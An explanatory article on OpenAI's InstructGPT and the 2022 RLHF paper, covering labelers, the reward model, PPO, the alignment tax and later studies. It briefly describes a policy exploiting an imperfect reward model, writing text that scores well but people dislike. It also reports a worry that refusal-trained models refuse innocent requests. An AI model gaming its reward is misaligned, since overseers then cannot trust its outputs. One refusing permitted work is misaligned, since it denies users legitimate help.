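# InstructGPT and the 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback

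## What was wrong with GPT-3, and whose judgements were used to change it?

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI announced on January 27, 2022. OpenAI made them by further training GPT-3, its 2020 text generator, on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of model outputs, so that it would do what a user asked. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and test models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The largest GPT-3 also has 175 billion. Ten months after announcing InstructGPT, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which grew out of the same work.

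### Next-token prediction

GPT-3 assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet, adjusting its parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Instructions are handled like any other text. The prompt (the text a user gives the model to respond to) serves as the opening of a document, and the output is a likely continuation.

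OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), attributed GPT-3's faults partly to this training. In its example, a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing, in a few sentences, for a six-year-old. GPT-3 responded with four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, since such a line on a web page could easily belong to a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer. Given the same prompt, InstructGPT began to tell the story of people going to the moon. In Axios's *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said that predicting the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task" for a user.

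Practiced users could still often get an answer from GPT-3 by writing the request as the start of a document that the answer would complete. One example prompt in the paper's appendix gives a passage and then a sentence, ending in a colon, in which the writer claims to have rephrased the passage for a second grader. With InstructGPT, the user can just ask for a summary that a second grader can follow.

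Ouyang and colleagues call GPT-3's training objective "misaligned" because predicting the text of web pages is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely. They wanted a model that is helpful, honest and harmless, criteria they took from Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Honesty means saying what one believes, but they had no way to read a model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. To assess harm, they first had people mark outputs as potentially harmful, but this took too much guessing about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

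The InstructGPT team changed GPT-3 by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns from those rankings to score outputs, and the first model is trained to get higher scores. Paul Christiano and colleagues had developed RLHF in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to improve a language model's summaries. The InstructGPT team followed the summarization procedure closely and extended it to nearly anything a customer might type.

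### The prompts

GPT-3's users seldom wrote instructions, so OpenAI had contractors write the first prompts. They wrote arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples (few-shot prompts), and tasks based on the uses people had described when applying for access to the API, OpenAI's interface for software developers. OpenAI trained an early instruction model on this material by imitation alone and put it on the API in January 2021.

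After that, customers supplied most of the prompts. They typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a notice warned them that OpenAI might train on what they wrote. OpenAI left out data from customers' working products, removed personal information from the training prompts, dropped near-duplicates and took at most about 200 prompts from any one user. The contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, still wrote most of the prompts for the imitation stage:

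| Training set | Prompts by labelers | Prompts by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model (RM): rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO): no human answers | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Customers contributed only requests, while labelers wrote the example answers, or demonstrations, and did all the ranking. The labelers' 11,295 prompts in the supervised set cover fewer than 11,295 separate tasks, because OpenAI made several training examples from each few-shot instruction by reshuffling its worked examples. The reinforcement learning prompts average six per customer, which implies a little over 5,000 customers.

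Labelers also sorted the ranking prompts by use. Generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%, open question answering 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. Summarization, the subject of the earlier RLHF work, made up 4.2%. A language classifier identified over 96% of the whole dataset as English, and Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or more.

### The labelers

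OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It kept the team small so researchers could stay in close contact with people doing the work full-time.

Candidates first took a four-part screening test, three parts of which measured how well their judgement matched the researchers' own. They flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, and ranked several outputs for the same prompt. On both tasks, researchers compared the results with their own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which researchers graded from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff at 6. In the fourth part, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt they could recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively do this for many groups,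 and it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

Nineteen labelers answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Each respondent accounts for five or six percentage points, and about half the team did not reply. Ouyang and colleagues describe their labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. This is imprecise because Bangladesh is in South Asia, and the published results on ethnicity have no South Asian category.

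Two training labelers who compared the same outputs agreed on the better one 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points), where chance would give about 50%. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high for such a varied task, and it is close to the 73% agreement among researchers in the summarization project. But a second group, whom OpenAI hired for testing and did not screen, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, so screening did not make the training labelers unusually like-minded.

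### The labeling guidelines

Researchers revised the instructions to labelers throughout the project. The excerpt in the paper comes from the final evaluations, and it defines three criteria:

- A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. It answers the question the user meant to ask, does not ramble, and does not assume that "football" means the American game.
- A truthful output contains accurate information and does not mislead. Asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a model should reject the premise; replying that the reasons are unclear counts as misleading.
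- A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property, the environment or institutions that people depend on.

When the criteria conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outranked helpfulness. Helpfulness came first only when one output was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not high-stakes, such as medicine, law or loan applications. If two outputs were similarly helpful but had different faults, labelers gave a lower rank to the one more likely to hurt an end user, and marked a tie if they could not tell. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

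While labeling the training data, however, the same people worked under the opposite priority. Helpfulness to the user came first, above truthfulness and harmlessness.

The published excerpt is therefore a poor guide to what the model learned. If a user asks for a cruel post about a neighbor, a well-written cruel post should rank above a polite refusal under the training rule, but usually below it under the evaluation rule. Rankings made under the training rule give a model no reason to refuse, and InstructGPT did mostly comply with harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues made this choice knowingly. They argue that acceptable risk differs from one application to another, and that a model that has learned to refuse may start refusing innocent requests.

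It is harder to say how much the switch affected the test results. Labelers marked only 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as sensitive, so harm can rarely have decided a ranking. Truthfulness matters for more prompts, because a fluent but made-up answer can look helpful on almost any factual question. If anything, the mismatch should have hurt InstructGPT's results, since the graders gave most weight to qualities that had lower priority in its training.

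### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues do not claim to have aligned GPT-3 with human values in general. In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?" they name the labelers, who produced the data; themselves and by extension OpenAI, since they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room; and the API customers, whose prompts determined which tasks the model was trained on. The customers were also an unusual sample, because for most of the project they came off a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. Labelers could not see who had written a prompt or why, so they had to guess the user's intention.

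To save money, OpenAI collected only one labeler's judgement for most comparisons. The agreement rate shows that a second labeler would often have chosen differently, but single judgements cannot show on which prompts. Ouyang and colleagues concede that even an accurate average of labelers' preferences may be the wrong target. They suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, labelers from that group might deserve more weight.

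Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three jobs that labelers can have: extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supplying independent evidence, or deciding with some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Coyne places InstructGPT in the first category, extension. On that reading, the team did not need to be more representative, since the labelers' task was to choose as OpenAI's researchers would have chosen. Coyne also finds inconsistencies, arguing that asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they can recognize treats them as independent experts, and that telling labelers to check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless doesn't specify whose standard to apply. The last criticism is a little harsh, given the page of definitions and examples in the guidelines, though the guidelines end by telling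 labelers to use their best judgement.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) offer indirect evidence on whether the labelers' own opinions reached the models. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the distribution of answers from each of 60 groups of Americans. They scored the similarity as 1 − W/(N − 1), where N is the number of ordered answers and W measures how much probability must move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other, so a perfect match scores 1.

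OpenAI's base model davinci matched very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally well, scoring 0.772 and 0.768 on a scale where higher means a closer match. The feedback-tuned text-davinci-003 matched the liberal group better, scoring 0.711 against 0.661 for the conservative group. Davinci matched people earning under $30,000 better than those earning $100,000 or more (0.801 against 0.777), while text-davinci-003 matched the richer group slightly better (0.708 against 0.692). The tuned model matched all four groups less closely than davinci did. It typically put over 99% of its probability on a single answer, and real groups are more divided than that.

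Santurkar and colleagues note that the favored groups resemble the labelers in the InstructGPT paper, but they do not conclude that the labelers were the cause. They tested OpenAI's commercial models, and OpenAI has not published the data or the workforce behind those. Their caution is right, and their own results support it. All nine models matched the views of Americans over 65 poorly, including the models with no feedback training, so a lack of older labelers cannot fully explain the mismatch. AI21's feedback-tuned model behaved much like the base models. Few of the surveyed labelers were American, and the researchers' instructions could have influenced the models as much as the labelers' backgrounds did.

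Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give a rating without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot based on how the question is put. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They did not test InstructGPT's data, which would be hard to check this way because most comparisons have only one label.

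Outsiders can check even less about later models. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found that companies described their annotators in a few early papers, including InstructGPT's, and then largely stopped. OpenAI has not described the labelers in its documents on GPT-4 and its successors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares a preference dataset to an opinion survey, where a narrow or opaque choice of respondents biases the result, and argues for releasing each annotator's labels. Nvidia has done this for HelpSteer2, which originally included only the mean of five people's scores.

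For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of several prompts on which opinions differ. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time, and their disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the participants' answers suggested and set others aside. The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds, because participants judged sample responses without reviewing the Spec itself, and the ranking model had already learned from human preference data. OpenAI also did not check its final proposals with the participants, all of whom had to be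 able to read English.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released the roughly 15,000 criteria that these participants had rated or written for 986 prompts, with about 17 people per prompt. The full dataset keeps contradictory criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. A condensed version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the pool. In a follow-up test, scores from either version correctly predicted a given person's preferred response a little over 60% of the time.

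## How do the three training stages work, and what is the alignment tax?

InstructGPT's training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reward modeling and reinforcement learning. The last stage made the model worse at some things GPT-3 could already do, such as translating French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. They recovered much of the lost performance by mixing GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning stage.

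### Supervised fine-tuning

In SFT, GPT-3 continues its next-token training on the labelers' example answers, a far smaller body of text than it was first trained on. After one pass through the examples, called an epoch, the model was already getting worse at predicting answers outside its training set, which is normally a sign to stop. OpenAI still trained the model for 16 epochs because the longer training produced answers that both the reward model and the labelers rated more highly.

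The two measures can disagree because an answer can be good without matching a particular labeler's wording. The validation loss (the prediction error on answers outside the training set) depends on the exact wording of those answers, so it can rise when a model assigns too much probability to other wordings, even good ones. OpenAI therefore picked its final SFT models by reward model score, which predicted human preferences better than the validation loss did.

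These 16-epoch models are the supervised baseline in the paper's comparisons. Reinforcement learning started from separate models, which OpenAI trained for two epochs on the demonstrations, with text from GPT-3's original training data making up 10% of the mix. The team also tried one epoch, and mixes of 0% and 50%. The 10% mix stood out in human ratings, although the choice made little difference overall.

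### The reward model

A reward model (RM) takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. OpenAI made one from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 by replacing its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces this number.

Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. OpenAI dropped ties. For each remaining pair, the difference between the two scores implies a probability that a labeler would prefer the first answer, and training raises the probability of the choices that labelers actually made. The loss for one prompt is:

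loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer in a pair, y_l is the other answer, and r is the score. The sum runs over all pairs, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) converts a difference in scores into a probability.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the other answer 0.2. The difference is 1, so the implied probability of the labeler's choice is σ(1), or about 0.73, and the pair's loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other answer, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would change the scores much more. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss. OpenAI fixed the zero point by shifting all the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

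Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, since each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model trained on the same answers repeatedly and overfitted within a single epoch. The team then put all of a prompt's pairs into the same batch, so that they contributed to a single update. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, because the model processed each answer only once.

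InstructGPT used a single 6B reward model to train policies of all three sizes. A 175B reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, and using it would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Sharing one reward model also made it easier to see the effect of policy size.

To test how well the reward models predict preferences, the team divided the labelers into five groups and trained on four groups at a time. The models picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the remaining group. These rates are close to how often two labelers agreed with each other, but the models were still wrong on more than a quarter of pairs, and nobody checks their scores in the next stage.

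### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The language model in training is now the policy. In each episode, it receives one customer prompt, writes one answer and gets one score from the reward model. OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times, with a new answer each time. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer did better than expected and less likely if it did worse.

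PPO needs a value function, which estimates the coming reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. OpenAI used another 6B network for this, initialized from the reward model. If the network predicts 1.0 and the answer receives a reward of 1.5, the answer has an advantage of +0.5. On an easier prompt where the prediction is 1.9, the same reward would give an advantage of −0.4, and PPO would make those tokens less likely.

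The clip ratio limits how far the policy moves on each batch of answers. PPO compares a token's new probability with its old one, from when the policy generated the answer. OpenAI set the clip ratio to 0.2, so a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once the ratio of new to old probability passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage brings none once it falls below 0.8. For example, if a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 brings no further gain. Each new batch resets the old probabilities, so the policy can still move a long way over many batches.

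The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty limits this longer drift by comparing the policy with the fixed supervised model from which reinforcement learning started. For each answer, OpenAI took the natural logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the supervised model, multiplied it by β = 0.02, and subtracted the result from the reward. Suppose a 50-token answer scores 1.5, and the policy makes each token twice as likely as the supervised model does. The logarithm is 50 × log 2, or about 34.7, so the penalty is 0.69 and the reward falls to 0.81. An answer that scores 1.2 and is equally likely under both models has no penalty, so it ends up with a higher reward.

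OpenAI needed this penalty because the reward model had learned mostly from answers by supervised models. As the policy moves away from such answers, the reward model's scores become less reliable, and the policy can write text that scores well but that people dislike. Human ratings were best when the penalty coefficient β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor both with no penalty and with β = 2.

InstructGPT's main models, PPO-ptx, also train on passages from GPT-3's original training data. The full objective is:

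objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

E stands for an average, and π_RL and π_SFT are probabilities under the policy and the supervised model. The first average, taken over customer prompts x and the policy's answers y, contains the reward model's score and the KL penalty. The second is taken over passages z of GPT-3's training text and rises as the policy gets better at predicting them, which was GPT-3's original task. The coefficient γ sets the weight of this task. OpenAI used 27.8 for PPO-ptx and 0 for the models the paper calls PPO. The two averages are on different scales, so a γ of 27.8 does not make the old text 27.8 times as important as the reward.

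### What the alignment tax was

The team added the γ term because early reinforcement learning runs had reduced the model's performance on public language benchmarks. OpenAI explained in its announcement that developers are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes a model worse at tasks people care about.

The table gives scores for the 175B models. SQuADv2 and DROP test the model on questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require counting or comparing numbers. Their F1 score measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. BLEU similarly compares translations with a reference, and in HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. Few-shot prompts include worked examples, while zero-shot prompts do not.

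| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
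| HellaSwag, zero-shot (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On SQuADv2, mixing in pretraining text recovered about four fifths of the performance lost in the zero-shot setting and all of that lost in the few-shot setting. On HellaSwag, PPO-ptx scored higher than GPT-3. Translation recovered only partly, and zero-shot DROP hardly recovered, with a final score 45% below GPT-3's. OpenAI overstated the result when it announced that there was no need to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that PPO-ptx still trails GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation.

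Reinforcement learning was not the only cause. SFT alone cut the zero-shot DROP score to 15.8, although this was the 16-epoch model, not the one PPO started from. With worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored slightly above GPT-3, so it evidently could still answer the questions. Some of the zero-shot loss may come from the form of its answers, since a full sentence gets a lower F1 score than the two or three words in the reference. Answer form cannot explain all the losses, because plain PPO lost 7.5 points on DROP even with worked examples.

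Some abilities improved. On RTE, a small test of whether a conclusion follows from a passage, zero-shot accuracy rose from 56% for GPT-3 to 70% for PPO and 67% for PPO-ptx.

### The KL penalty, mixing and compute

Increasing the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to an earlier model, did not fully restore scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and the reward dropped sharply. The team tested this on the 1.3B model without any mixing, raising β as high as 2.0, 100 times its usual value. In these tests, they also measured the distance from the original GPT-3 instead of the supervised model.

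The likely reason is that the penalty compares the models only on the policy's answers to customers' prompts. Few of those prompts were questions about a passage, so training could change parameters that matter for DROP without much changing the answers to customers. A large penalty therefore blocked the improvements that customers wanted and gave little protection elsewhere. The original training text covers a far wider range of language, and training on it directly maintains the model's ability to predict that text.

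Mixing in old text doubled the training time, because OpenAI used eight passages of it for every reinforcement learning episode. With four passages, the policy often became worse at predicting the old text as training went on. Preliminary runs with 32 got better human ratings but took several times as long. Even with mixing, the 1.3B model's DROP and SQuADv2 scores started above GPT-3's but fell slightly below them when the team trained it for twice as many episodes.

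Training the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. The 175B SFT model took 4.9. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. These figures leave out the labelers' time. OpenAI concluded that so little training could not have taught the model many new abilities, and that it mostly "unlocks" ones that GPT-3 already had.

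### Later tests of the tax

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trade-off in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. In each of several rounds in the main experiments, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-reward answer. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation declined, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined. They measured losses relative to a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so their results would not show a loss from the supervised stage, like the one on DROP.

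Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF was the most effective remedy. Mixing in pretraining text beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suggest that such a small sample of the original data cannot cover every ability. This raises a doubt about PPO-ptx, because OpenAI chose its mixing coefficient using SQuADv2 and DROP, which both test reading comprehension. But results from a 3B model don't establish what would have worked best at 175B. Both teams found that a larger KL penalty only partly reduced the losses.

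More recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than SFT. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested them on other tasks. Performance on these other tasks fell sharply after SFT but hardly at all after reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference to training on answers the model has just written, rather than to the KL penalty, because removing the penalty changed little in most of their settings. SFT caused much less forgetting when they generated new training answers from the current model at the start of each epoch.

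Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning. They argue that forgetting depends on how far a model's outputs on the new task have moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, they could also work out which correct labels would move the model least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

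InstructGPT's results were the opposite. Plain PPO scored 14 points below SFT on zero-shot SQuADv2 and almost 13 below on zero-shot translation. The type of reward may explain the difference. Both newer studies rewarded answers that a program could check for correctness, whereas OpenAI trained its policy for 256,000 episodes on scores from an imperfect reward model. The newer results aren't evidence that RLHF on human preferences avoids the alignment tax.

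For reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, researchers have mostly studied the alignment tax of training a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples. When the examples had short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, the share of harmful answers on a safety test fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. When the examples had longer reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the share of harmful answers fell only to 30.8%. These results are weak evidence about RLHF because the training was supervised, and the short examples may have partly taught the model to stop thinking too early.

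The source of the safety examples also seems to matter. A model that DeepSeek trained on outputs of its R1 system lost only one point on the science test when Huang and colleagues used the longer examples, which came from a related DeepSeek model. But its harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a better balance between safety and reasoning when a model generates its own safety examples. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), supervised safety training weakened reasoning, while reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning.

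Average scores can hide large differences in the alignment tax between tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on preferences about financial filings, with an added supervised term to help it retain its abilities. Over eight runs, performance fell by 0.55 points on extracting information, 3.52 on producing structured data and 30 on a routing task, for an average loss of about 11 points across the three tasks.

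Accuracy tests also don't measure some drawbacks of alignment. The literature review in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) covers evidence that RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied and that tuning makes its confidence a less reliable guide to whether it is right. Text-davinci-003 showed this loss of variety when it answered the Pew survey questions with near-certainty.

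## Was a 1.3B model really better than the 175B GPT-3?

On prompts from OpenAI's customers, labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. This is the paper's best-known result, but it doesn't mean that the small model was more capable. The 1.3B model scored 55.2% on zero-shot HellaSwag, against 78.1% for GPT-3, and 25.8 BLEU on French translation, against 38.9.

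### How labelers compared the models

The test set had 3,196 prompts, all from customers whose prompts OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Labelers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked the answers to the same prompt. Each model's win rate was how often labelers preferred its answer to the 175B SFT model's. The researchers chose that model as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group.

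The claim about the 1.3B model comes from these win rates. The small model beat the SFT model more often than GPT-3 did, so it ranks higher. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, since two models can beat the same baseline on different kinds of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues give direct percentages only for models of equal size. At 175B, labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points).

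GPT-3 did better when the researchers put a few-shot prefix before the user's instruction. Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to this version 71% of the time (±4), and the 1.3B model still ranked above it. Two researchers had each spent an hour writing candidate prefixes, then used the reward model's scores to choose one. This brief effort closed a good part of the gap, and a customer who had spent weeks refining a prompt for one task might have closed more.

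The test prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because customers had written them for earlier instruction-following models. The team repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off at the third. The larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on these prompts, but the results were otherwise much the same, so prompt format alone did not explain GPT-3's low ranking.

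The team also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (±4 for both). Although each of these models learned from about a million examples, they were only about as good as GPT-3 with the prefix and worse than the SFT model, which had learned from fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets favor tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' prompts.

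### Would other people have agreed?

A model could win such a test by learning the tastes of the 40 people who trained it. To check for this, OpenAI used its second, unscreened group of labelers, who had produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did. The reward model experiment supports this result, since accuracy fell only slightly on labelers whose rankings were not in the model's training data.

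Neither test gives much evidence about the wider public. The reward model experiment held out members of the same screened team, and the second group came from the same two companies and did the same paid task. The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy to agree on, because people with very different tastes will all prefer an answer over a list of unrelated questions. OpenAI wrote that its procedure did not guarantee alignment with "any broader group" and called for more work on prompts where people disagree.

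More recent surveys suggest that the choice of raters matters most when the models are closer in quality. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey were mostly young. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that people's preferences varied widely within each of five countries, while language models gave similar answers in almost every language tested. Labelers can rank only the answers they are shown, so if those answers are all alike, labelers can't express a preference for something different.

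### Truthfulness

On closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, OpenAI's labelers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's.

The supervised (SFT) model made up facts even less often. Charts in OpenAI's announcement, which combine all model sizes, put the rate at 41.4% for GPT-3, 17.2% for InstructGPT and 7.8% for the SFT model. Imitating demonstrations was apparently enough to remove most of the invented facts, and the rate was higher in the models that also went through reinforcement learning. Length may be one reason, since the demonstrations averaged 38 tokens on labelers' prompts and 88 on customers', and short answers have less room for made-up details. The ranking rule may also have contributed, because it put helpfulness above truthfulness.

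TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, such as the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. The results section, which relies on human ratings, describes the improvement as "small but significant".

The larger claim matches the automatic scores, which came from language models trained to grade the answers. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, these models rated 25.1% of the 175B GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 68.9% of InstructGPT's. In the acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the gains. The human ratings are more trustworthy, and the introduction should have used them.

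The two methods give opposite results for the 1.3B model. It scored 28.5% with the automatic graders, against 19.3% for the untuned GPT-3 model of the same size, but did slightly worse than that model in the human ratings. So although labelers ranked it above the 175B GPT-3, the human ratings on this test don't show it to be more truthful than an untuned model of its own size.

When the prompt told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the PPO models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 more often confidently stated something false.

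### Toxicity and bias

The researchers measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, in which a model continues the opening of a sentence. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". The Perspective API, an automatic service, scored the results. The sample had an unusually high number of toxic openings, so the scores are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

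The researchers measured bias with Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which consist of pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, a mechanic calls to say that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. The researchers calculated the probability a model gave each sentence and converted the two probabilities into entropy, H = −Σ P log₂ P. A model with no preference gives each sentence a probability of 0.5 and scores 1 bit, the maximum. A model that gives one sentence 0.9 and the other 0.1 scores 0.47 bits.

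| Test (175B models) | Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| | Respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| | Offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |
| Winogender entropy (higher is better) | None | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| | Respectful | 0.796 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy (higher is better) | None | 0.410 | 0.413 |
| | Respectful | 0.362 | 0.243 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and it was much more toxic when the prompt asked for offensive language. Both differences arose because InstructGPT followed instructions better. Labelers who rated continuations of 1,729 openings also found InstructGPT less toxic with the respectful instruction and about the same as GPT-3 without it. The SFT model was the least toxic, but labelers liked its continuations least, possibly because many were very short or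 broken. On customers' own prompts, sexual, violent and abusive content was equally rare for GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

InstructGPT showed no improvement on the bias tests and scored worse when instructed to be respectful. But the tests use entropy, which is a crude measure of bias because a model that strongly favors "she" for the mechanic gets the same low score as one that strongly favors "he". Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias and suggest that instructed models become more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices are stereotypical.

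### What InstructGPT still got wrong

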